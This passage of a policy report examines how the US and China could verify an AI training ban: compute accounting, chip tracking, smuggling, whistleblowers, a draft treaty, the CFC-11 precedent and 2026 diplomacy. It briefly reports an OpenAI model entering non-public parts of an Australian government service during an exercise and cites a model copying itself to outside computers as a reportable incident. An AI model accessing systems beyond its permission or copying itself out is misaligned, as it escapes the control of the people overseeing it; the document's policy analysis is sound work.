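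The working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes the first two in detail. It proposes that inspectors at declared sites check whether a training run happened as its owner described it, whether the resulting model obeys the rules, and whether the chips were used for anything else. Even perfect inspections of declared sites would achieve little if hidden sites were easy to build, because a government planning to cheat would look for the weakest check. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it would miss the 1,000 chips in case B.

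### What a declared data centre has been computing

Suppose China declares a data centre with 20,000 H100s, and its operator keeps a record of every job the chips run. Foreign inspectors could then use compute accounting: they estimate how many operations the chips could have performed, subtract the declared jobs and ask what happened to the rest. In 90 days, at 4×10^14 operations a second each, the chips could perform about 6.2×10^25 operations. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, would take 1.6% of that. The inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 98% of the site's capacity to rule out a single prohibited run.

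Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover both declared and undeclared sites without help from the others.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the jobs they run | Early versions exist; robust ones may need new chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Weaker versions could fit existing equipment; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
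| Sensors | Meters track power use, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the devices and analysis need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Already exists |

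The chip-level records would be the most precise. They depend on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced related features, but researchers keep finding ways around such protections. Intel reported that in 2024, 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in its own and AMD's versions. Each government would also have to trust chips that its rival might have designed or tampered with. If the existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

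Network taps and sensors avoid some of this difficulty because they are separate devices that both governments could take apart and examine. A tap can help distinguish training from running a finished model, because chips exchange far more data during training. A power meter can show that a job used more electricity than it should have, which suggests that the chips were also doing something else. But these devices provide only indirect evidence of a chip's activity, and Baker and colleagues think they suit situations in which a small undeclared fraction of the computing does not matter much. Under a limit as low as 10^24 operations, even a small undeclared fraction would matter a great deal.

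*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of what a cluster did without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from that evidence whether the declared job was genuine and legal, and the method would not find undeclared chips.

Cruder methods could be used sooner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They also favour limiting the connections between chips. For example, an operator might arrange its chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.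 As a last resort, inspectors can have the power switched off and check that it stays off.

Two governments could verify a severe ban sooner than a permissive one, because it is much easier to confirm that chips are idle or poorly connected than that a busy data centre trained only permitted models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security that would deter a competent state from cheating, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress since it was made. Funding was also limited, and Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading design, a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip.

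### Checking a training run without learning its secrets

An inspector who could copy a model's weights could steal the product of a very expensive training run. Military data might be even more sensitive. The inspected state therefore needs proof that the inspectors will learn almost nothing except whether it obeyed the rule.

One answer is a trusted cluster, a small computing centre that the two states secure jointly. It would work roughly as follows:

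1. During training, the developer saves its code, its data and snapshots of the unfinished model.
2. The inspecting state supplies the computers for the trusted cluster and guards them against tampering, so that it can believe their results.
3. The inspected state controls the room around them. It blocks radio signals, monitors the cables and searches people on their way out.
4. The developer loads the saved material into the cluster, and the inspectors choose random stretches of the run.
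5. The cluster repeats those stretches from one snapshot to the next and compares the results with the developer's.
6. A very short answer leaves the room, perhaps only "pass" or "fail".

The inspectors never see the weights, and the developer cannot choose which stretches of training they test. But repeating the training may not give exactly the same numbers, so the test has to allow small differences, which a developer could try to use to hide cheating. A developer might also invent snapshots for a run that never took place. Baker and colleagues list further tests against such forgeries, but the problem is not fully solved.

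Another approach, Confidential Computing, uses features inside the chip to keep both sides' information encrypted while an agreed program runs, so inspectors can test a model without seeing it or revealing their test questions to the developer. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation. A pilot with a cooperative company is far easier than inspecting a rival state, which could employ skilled hackers and would have physical control of the chips.

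A fixed test can also miss a trick that its designers did not foresee. Human inspectors could follow up on odd results, but they would have to see more of the developer's information. AI auditors might do this work instead and then have their memories wiped. But both governments would first have to trust the auditors, and it is unclear when AI agents will be reliable enough.

Secrecy also limits ordinary inspections. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of a training site, and sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. These concessions would make it easier for armed forces to accept inspections, but a cheating government would then have reason to put its project at a sensitive site.

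### Finding chips that nobody declared

Following a chip from the factory is easier than finding it later in an unmarked building. Inspectors would record each chip when it was made, check it again after packaging and assembly into a server, and confirm its arrival at a declared data centre. After that, the owner would need permission to move the chip and, once it wore out, would have to prove that it had been destroyed.

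The supply chain makes this feasible. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on the chips. But China is building its own supply chain. Records kept in Taiwan would not cover Huawei's chips, so foreign inspectors would need access to the factories that make them.

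If new chips were tracked successfully, inspectors would only have to search for those made before the agreement began, which is still a large task. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

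Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods would be to foreign inspectors looking for clusters of various sizes. The ratings are their judgements, not the results of trials.

| Method | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting by owners | High | High | High |
| Sales and supply records | High | High | High |
| Inspections of suspected sites | High | High | High |
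| Satellites and aircraft | High | Some | None |
| Electricity monitoring | High | None | None |
| Watching the black market | High | High | High |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Some | Some | Some |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | High | High |

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment, waste heat and power lines. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would show up in the images. A state might try to hide a data centre inside an aluminium smelter, which also uses a great deal of power, but inspectors could visit every smelter. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable for data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. Case B would need about 1.5 megawatts, which is below the 10-megawatt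 threshold.

Inspections score well in the table even for 100 chips, but only because inspectors would recognise the equipment once inside. They would need some other way to find the site.

### What outsiders can learn about a Chinese data centre

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. If a private research group can make such an estimate, an intelligence agency with better satellites should be able to check whether the sizes on China's official list are believable for its largest sites.

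Outside estimates of this kind depend on knowing which chips are inside. A building's cooling and power supply indicate how much electricity it can use, but Huawei's best chips do less computing per unit of electricity than Nvidia's. If the operator filled some halls with smuggled Nvidia chips, an estimate that assumed Huawei chips would be too low. An inspector could identify the chips by opening a sample of servers.

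Horinger was also a known site, so the estimate provides little evidence about whether anyone could find a secret one. Even a perfect estimate of its capacity would not show whether the chips were being used to train a prohibited model or to answer customers' questions.

### Smuggled chips

Chips are hard to track after they are sold. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls.

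Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips but had found no proof, and Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments. The Justice Department was also investigating. Nvidia had the sales records and a strong legal reason to find out, but it could not say where all the chips had gone. Inspectors under an agreement would need a right of entry that a customer could not refuse.

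Scher and colleagues guess that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Even 100,000 would be enough for 100 groups like the one in case B. Chinese customs have no record of the smuggled chips, so the two states would have to combine what they know. American officials can get records from the manufacturers and the first buyers, while Chinese police can question the dealers and repair shops that handle the chips later.

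New chips could report roughly where they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which trusted servers at known locations send a message to a chip and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within two milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves less, because the network may be busy.

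The method needs no site visit and reveals only the chip's approximate location. It fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then respond in its place. It also does little about chips that have already been smuggled, because their owners could refuse to install the necessary software. But if a chip stopped responding, inspectors would have a reason to ask its last known owner to produce it.

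### Rented computing power

A Chinese company does not need to smuggle chips if it can rent them in another country. Mollman mentions lawmakers' concern about Chinese companies using computing power remotely and buying chips through middlemen in South-East Asia. A location check would not detect remote use, since the chips are where their owner says they are. Inspectors need to know who is using them and for what.

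*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes two checks. Officials can compare a customer's stated use with its line of business and question mismatches, such as a small furniture company renting 1,000 AI chips. This check is not intrusive, and officials already do something similar for exported goods. They could also audit how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer. Such audits would be new and would expose more commercial information, but officials would also learn more from them.

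*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an analogy between companies that rent out chips and banks, which have to know their customers and report suspicious payments. The analogy breaks down when a developer owns its chips, because no middleman sees what it does. The analogy also suggests how customers would evade the audits. Just as money launderers split large payments into small ones, a developer could rent 100 chips from each of ten companies under different names.

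Splitting a training run in this way used to be very inefficient, but Scher and Thiergart expect better distributed training methods to let many data centres act as one. This is one reason they would track chips instead of searching for suspicious buildings. Auditors would have to compare records from different cloud companies and look for customers with the same owners, payments or staff.

If a Chinese company trained a prohibited model in Malaysia, Malaysia and China might each blame the other for failing to stop it. An agreement would have to make at least one of them, and preferably both, responsible for reporting each customer.

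### Staff who talk and the risks they take

Large AI projects need many people, and any of them might talk. Published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues. These lists leave out many of the builders, electricians and suppliers who would also notice a secret data centre. Witnesses can also expose tampering, because someone has to alter the chips or forge the records.

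A good programme would offer a telephone line and also have inspectors meet staff regularly and in person, so that employees would not draw attention to themselves by asking to talk. Employees would see parts of what their employer had declared, because they cannot report a false statement they have never read. Interviews work even on people who do not intend to reveal anything, since members of a group that has agreed on a lie may contradict each other about details. To protect other secrets, the two states could agree in advance on the subjects inspectors may ask about.

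The people best placed to expose a violation have weak protection. In China, anyone who gives state secrets to foreigners can go to prison for life, and the authorities decide what counts as a state secret. An offer of asylum abroad might not help some DeepSeek employees much, because they have already had to hand in their passports and their relatives would usually still be in China.

American employees have more protection, but it is uneven. California's SB 53 covers some of them, and Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed a federal law to protect people who report dangers from AI. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers. Someone who told Chinese inspectors about a classified American project could face prosecution under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

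Scher and colleagues propose that every member state ban retaliation against informants, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent them from reporting, and offer them and their families asylum. These promises matter most when the employer is a private company. If the government itself is cheating, informants depend on the people they have accused to protect them, at least until they reach another country.

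A secret project may have fewer witnesses in future. AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, so such a project may need fewer engineers than the published credits suggest. A government could also choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely.

Intelligence agencies can look for evidence of any kind of violation without the other state's permission. But a government may fail to convince anyone else of a violation unless it publishes the message it intercepted, and publishing could lose it the source. In cases of private evasion, however, a quiet warning to the other government would often be enough.

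### Whether the other government punishes its own violators

A foreign government has to judge a state's determination to enforce the law from what that state's officials do when they find a violation or someone tells them about one, because no sensor can measure determination.

Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to work out who is to blame for a violation. A government should normally discover a violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors do. If it reports the case promptly, it was probably not involved. If inspectors find a large cluster that local officials plainly knew about but never reported, they have reason to suspect that the state is cheating.

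This inference is strong for a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but weak for 1,000 chips in a warehouse, because honest police could easily miss them. A government could also report a few small private offenders to build a good reputation while it protected a state laboratory. The number of prosecutions is therefore poor evidence by itself. It would be more useful to know whether the police had ever acted against a favoured company.

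Two tests would be harder to fake. In the first, each government gives the other tips about suspected private projects and records how long the other's police take to enter the site. In the second, a joint team runs the blind search for test clusters in both countries, so that each government sees the other's results directly. A good result would be strong evidence that a government can search, but weaker evidence that it is willing to search its own military.

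The United States also reveals more about its enforcement failures than China does. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Senator Elizabeth Warren asks why the government let Huang put profits ahead of national security. Chinese officials can learn from such a hearing that American export enforcement has gaps. American officials have few comparable sources on China and rely much more on official announcements. Regular access to Chinese case files and the investigators who handled them would reduce the imbalance, though Beijing could still choose which files existed.

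### The agreement MIRI drafted

Scher and colleagues combine many of these methods in a full draft treaty published in November 2025. It aims to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that it could destroy humanity, and to halt progress before an AGI could automate the research leading to it. The treaty bans new training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. Without the second limit, a developer could start from a strong open-weight model and do only the last part of the training.

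China and the United States would initially form the Executive Council, which has to agree unanimously before it acts. A Coalition Technical Body under a director-general would do the daily work, subject to either country's veto. The main steps are:

1. Within 120 days, each state finds every cluster above 16 H100s, moves it to a declared site if necessary, and gives the Technical Body a list. It updates the list at least every 90 days.
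2. Owners give 14 days' notice before they move chips, and the Technical Body has to approve each move.
3. Before any run above 10^22 operations, the developer submits its code, data and an estimate of the run's size. Inspectors from both China and the United States must approve it in writing at the site.
4. Such runs may use only training methods on an approved list, and the Technical Body can order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities.
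5. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, its owner has to switch the chips off.

The draft also bans or monitors research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spread training across many sites, or improve AI chips. It leaves alone research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. The research rules are one of the draft's most controversial parts, but without them algorithmic progress would soon make the limits outdated.

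Governments would enforce the research ban through interviews, checks on where specialists work, and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people at most are critical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes the same scarcity of experts and researchers' need for computing power to test their ideas, both of which make secret research easier to notice. The paper also considers the likely automation of research, which would leave inspectors fewer people to interview but would require chips they could count.

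The draft faces several objections:

- **Political will.** Neither government now wants to stop AI development. Scher and colleagues accept this and propose starting with voluntary disclosures. They expect leaders to change their minds if they come to believe that the danger is real.
- **Abuse of power.** A system that tracks chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. The reply is that a private company or a state in control of superintelligence would have far more power over everyone else. That reply is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence soon.
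- **Rapid breakout.** The chips would still exist, so a state that left the agreement could start a large training run at once. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that the time left to respond shrinks as computing power grows. Destroying the chips would give more warning, but it would also end their peaceful uses.
- **Slow registration.** The timetable expects clusters above 1,000 H100s to be under monitoring by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. At 4×10^14 operations a second per chip, a group that hid 900 chips until day 100 could perform about 3×10^24 operations, three times the limit.

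Its rule on challenge inspections may be a greater weakness. A state that suspects a hidden site can request one, and once the Executive Council agrees, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, inspectors may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. But the Council decides by consensus, so either China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's own Executive Council vote against it.

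A veto would look suspicious, and both countries could still gather their own intelligence. But a government might veto an inspection to protect an unrelated military secret, and its rival could not tell whether it was hiding a violation. The Convention's voting rule would not work either, because the Council would have only two members. A better rule would give each side a fixed number of inspections a year that the other could not refuse. The draft already sets a maximum of 20 a year in each country.

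### Which methods would catch the three test cases

In case A, the company uses a known data centre, so inspectors know where to go. If the agreement limited the connections between the company's chips or required unused chips to stay switched off, inspectors could probably stop the run with methods that are available now or nearly so. If the company could keep training permitted models at full speed, inspectors would need better sensors or chip records to find a prohibited run among the permitted ones. Until they had those, they would depend heavily on information from employees. Without an agreement, a foreign government could see from satellites that the data centre was busy, but only spies or informants could tell it why.

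In case B, satellites and electricity data would be nearly useless. An audit of large customers could expose a group that rented its chips from one provider. If the group bought chips after tracking began, an inventory should reveal that they were missing. Smuggled chips bought earlier would leave the fewest traces, so the best hope of detection would be a dealer, technician or colleague who talked. Foreign inspectors could not search every warehouse in China or the United States, so each government would have to rely mainly on the other's police. Evidence of domestic enforcement is therefore more useful here than any device in a declared data centre.

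In case C, the state controls the site, the staff and the police. Satellite images would show a large military data centre but not its purpose. A chip inventory might reveal missing chips, but only if it was extremely accurate. China has received about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, or roughly two million H100s, so a count that was 99% complete would still leave 20,000 unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies and defectors would have the best chance of exposing an undeclared site.

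Tests that protect secrets matter most at declared military sites, because they could let a government prove that its chips were simulating weather or weapons without showing a rival the simulation. Until those tests are reliable, to clear such a site of suspicion, a government will have to either let foreign inspectors look closely at the work done there or switch off the chips.

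## How reliable the checks must be, and what the two governments have agreed so far

No set of checks will catch every secret project, but the checks only have to catch enough projects before completion to deter a government from cheating. How many they catch in time depends heavily on how long a training run takes.

### A worked example of detection over time

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how quickly searchers would find a covert cluster (a group of AI chips hidden from inspectors). Suppose a government secretly trains a prohibited model on 1,000 chips, the same number as the group in case B. The run needs 10^25 operations, and each chip sustains 4×10^14 operations a second. Together the chips perform 4×10^17 operations a second, so the run takes 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

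Suppose also that inspectors, informants and foreign spies together have a 10% chance of discovering the cluster in any 30-day month. The project survives one month with probability 0.9, two months with probability 0.9 × 0.9, and so on. Over a run of T months, the chance of discovery is

p = 1 − 0.9^T

For a run of 289 days, T is about 9.6 and p is 64%. If better methods then cut the operations needed sixfold, which is about a year's progress by Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the run takes 48 days and p falls to 16%. After another year of progress at that rate, the run takes 8 days and p falls to 3%.

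In the earlier model of cheating, a government that sees no danger in AGI, and would gain as much from an undetected project as it would lose if caught, holds back only if the chance of detection, p, is above 50%. For the 289-day run p is above 50%, but for the 48-day run it is so low that even a government that saw some danger, and needed only a 30% chance of detection to deter it, would be tempted to cheat. If the chance of detection is 10% a month, a run has to last about 197 days for p to reach 50%.

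Discovery also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. If a month passes between the first solid evidence and the chips being shut down, the chance of stopping the longer run drops only from 64% to 60%, but the chance of stopping the shorter run drops from 16% to 6%.

### What would improve the odds

The table starts from the 48-day run and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Length of run | Chance of discovery before it ends |
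|---|---|---|
| None | 48 days | 16% |
| The cheater can gather only 167 chips | 289 days | 64% |
| The cheater can gather only 100 chips | 482 days | 82% |
| The monthly chance of discovery rises to 35% | 48 days | 50% |
| The monthly chance of discovery rises to 47% | 48 days | 64% |

A lower legal limit on chips does nothing by itself, since a government hiding 1,000 of them is already ignoring the limit. It helps if it extends registration and tracking to smaller owners, which makes it harder to collect chips unnoticed. Smaller clusters are harder to spot, but their runs take longer, and the extra time for discovery offsets much of that difficulty. A run on 100 chips still has an even chance of being discovered if the monthly chance is a little above 4%. On 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, the smaller run would take more than eight years.

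Detection would have to become much faster to achieve the same thing. Raising the monthly chance of detection from 10% to 35% would mean finding about a third of hidden clusters within a month of their starting work, in a country the size of China or the United States.

Heavier penalties lower the threshold while p stays at 16%. To be deterred, a government that would gain 10 by cheating and sees no danger in AGI would have to expect to lose about 54 if caught. If it put the danger at 4, a loss of about 29 would be enough. But a cheater might doubt that its rival would impose sanctions that severe.

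The assumption of a steady 10% a month is too pessimistic in one way, because a cheater has to collect the chips first and will probably need experiments and failed runs before the final one. If three months of preparation carry the same monthly risk of detection as the run itself, the chance of catching the 48-day project rises to about 38%.

It is also too optimistic because some clusters are much better hidden than others. Suppose half of them face a 20% monthly chance of discovery and the other half face none. The average in the first month is still 10%, but searchers would find only about 44% of the 289-day projects before they finished, and a competent government would try to make its cluster one of those that searchers can't find. The Soviet germ weapons programme stayed hidden for about 17 years before its rivals had strong proof. A 10% monthly chance of discovery would almost certainly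 have exposed it within four years, so that figure is probably too high for case C.

### How foreign monitors caught the CFC-11 emissions

The closest precedent for one country checking how well another polices its own territory concerns CFC-11, a gas that factories once used for making insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. The amount in the air should then have fallen steadily, with only old foam and refrigerators still leaking it.

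In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although no country had reported making any of the gas. The team's stations were in remote places such as Hawaii, so it could narrow the likely source only to eastern Asia. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted to its investigators that they used the gas.

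Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed the search in 2019 with measurements from Gosan, on a South Korean island, and Hateruma, an island in southern Japan. Both stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions, and the researchers used weather models to trace the air's path. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei, the two provinces where local officials had disabled pollution monitors during the same years. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The source of the rest is uncertain, partly because large areas of the world have no station close enough to detect their emissions.

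In 2018 Beijing sent inspectors to foam makers and chemical plants across the country and closed illegal production sites. Two further papers in *Nature* reported the result in 2021. Montzka's group found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, roughly back to their 2008–2012 level. Sunyoung Park and colleagues, using the two island stations, found that eastern China emitted 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes less than its annual level in 2014–2017.

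Foreigners detected the violation, the Chinese government found and punished the offenders, and foreigners used the same instruments to confirm that the policing had worked, so nobody had to trust a Chinese official's word. Exposure may not have caused all of the decline in emissions, though. Park's group found that emissions of two related chemicals began to fall a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already shrinking in 2017 or 2018, possibly because of China's general campaign against air pollution.

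Computing is harder to police than CFC-11. The gas drifts across borders and stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years, so a scientist in South Korea can collect the evidence without permission from anyone in China. Training an AI model sends nothing comparable abroad. Any release of newly made CFC-11 is also a violation, whereas the heat from a building full of chips may come from legal work. The CFC-11 offenders were small companies saving money on foam, and the Chinese state had no reason to protect them once the world knew. The case therefore resembles private evasion and offers little guidance on how Beijing would treat a laboratory it valued.

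It also took more than five years from the start of the extra emissions to the first public report, and about another year for the emissions to fall. The ozone layer can survive such a delay, although Park's group estimated that foam in eastern China might hold up to 112,000 tonnes of additional gas that will leak for decades. But in five years, a group with 1,000 chips could finish the 289-day run six times.

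### Domestic duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better model for the wording of an AGI agreement than the Montreal Protocol, which mostly sets national totals. Article VII of the convention requires each member to police its own people. A member must make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the convention forbids the state to do, and must extend that law to its citizens abroad. It must also name a national authority to deal with other members, and help them with investigations. It may not tolerate prohibited work in any place under its control, including military laboratories.

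A 1995 attack in Japan shows why such laws matter. Members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway. The cult had built a plant to make the gas, but Japan had signed the convention without yet ratifying it and had no law against manufacturing sarin. The police therefore had less reason to intervene before the attack. American police would be in a similar position with the group in case B, whose training breaks no law.

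China and the United States both ratified the convention in April 1997. Congress did not pass the American implementing law until October 1998, and inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000. The law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest check on a suspected violator. Even a treaty that nearly every country has joined can therefore impose a clear duty to police but provide only weak means of checking that members fulfill it.

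### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Before 2026, the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI was about nuclear weapons. In late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use them, as the Asia Society recounts.

The current talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026)). Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. A month later, the Asia Society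 noted that Washington had still issued no matching statement.

On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry afterwards described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

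Xi's visit to Washington later that week strengthened it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the Chinese government's statement, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contain nearly the same two commitments. The governments will hold a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. However, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs.

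The incident channel has few public rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it. Seven weeks later, the governments had still not said who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had no agreed rule for deciding whether to report the incident. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, a writer for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident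 for an attack.

### The "minimum guardrails" of 19 November

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition". The headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) takes its phrase from that interview, but suggests that the two leaders reached a new agreement.

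The Chinese embassy's account is even vaguer. According to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), the embassy said Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but its account contains no specific new rules. "Minimum guardrails" is therefore Trump's description of a shared attitude, and neither government has published a text defining the guardrails.

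Bessent described a more definite commitment the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If Beijing confirms this, the commitment would extend the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. But it covers only how armed forces use AI, so a military laboratory could train AGI in secret, as in case C, without breaking it, as long as a human was involved in every major operation.

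It is less clear whether the dialogue held its promised November round. On 10 November Bessent expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. A week later the governments had announced no separate date, and accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe a conversation between the leaders, not a session of officials. The officials may have met without announcing it. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year.

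Nothing the two governments have published requires either of them to police its AI developers, whether by limiting training, searching for hidden clusters, inspecting companies or punishing anyone. The incident channel doesn't require them to look for incidents either. It would help territorial policing most if each government used it to pass on tips about suspected private projects in the other's country, but neither has proposed this.

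The dialogue is also fragile. It takes place within the two countries' trade talks, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent leads for the United States because Trump put him in charge of the trade negotiations, but the Asia Society says that the Treasury has little history of working on AI and that his small staff will be stretched. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

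Asked in an interview about working with Democrats on AI, Trump said he would not veto reasonable safeguards, though he objected to any that would destroy trillions of dollars in value, according to News Made Clear. His openness to safeguards was one encouraging sign for American law, but a ban on AGI training could easily be among those he objects to.

### Steps from talking to checking

The Asia Society expects the dialogue to take at least one to two years and to produce a flexible set of technical channels and small confidence-building measures rather than a single arms-control treaty. A series of reciprocal steps, each somewhat more revealing than the last, would suit that forecast. Neither government would have to take the next step until the other had completed the previous one. The steps below start with those that need almost no trust and end with those that would test a government's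 honesty.

**Agreeing on testing methods.** Bessent has put pre-release tests of advanced models on the American agenda, but China's public summary of the dialogue does not include them. EconoTimes cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks cooperation might start with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. According to the Asia Society, the easiest subject may be tests of whether a model can help someone build nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, since neither country wants that knowledge to reach third parties. Cyberattacks are a harder subject because each country accuses the other of them.

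Such an exchange would prove that each side has people who can recognise a dangerous model, and would give them counterparts to call, but it would not show that either government intends to stop such a model. The main objection is that a good test for dangerous abilities contains dangerous information, and could help a rival build better weapons or train a model to pass the test. American officials have become more secretive about this work. The Asia Society reports that in June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the new executive order took effect.

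The two governments could list the events that require one to alert the other, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and set a deadline for the call. They could then hold unannounced drills to test whether a competent official answers at night and can reach someone with authority over the company concerned. However, companies may hide accidents from their own governments, and a government may hesitate to admit an accident that reveals how advanced its models are. An alert system also would not detect a secret project that had no incidents.

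Each government would publish its enforcement actions, giving the rule, the evidence and the outcome whenever it stopped or punished a developer. The CAC now publicly lists only the models it accepts, and the Commerce Department sent its order against Anthropic's models in a private letter. Regular publication would give each government a record of the other's enforcement to study.

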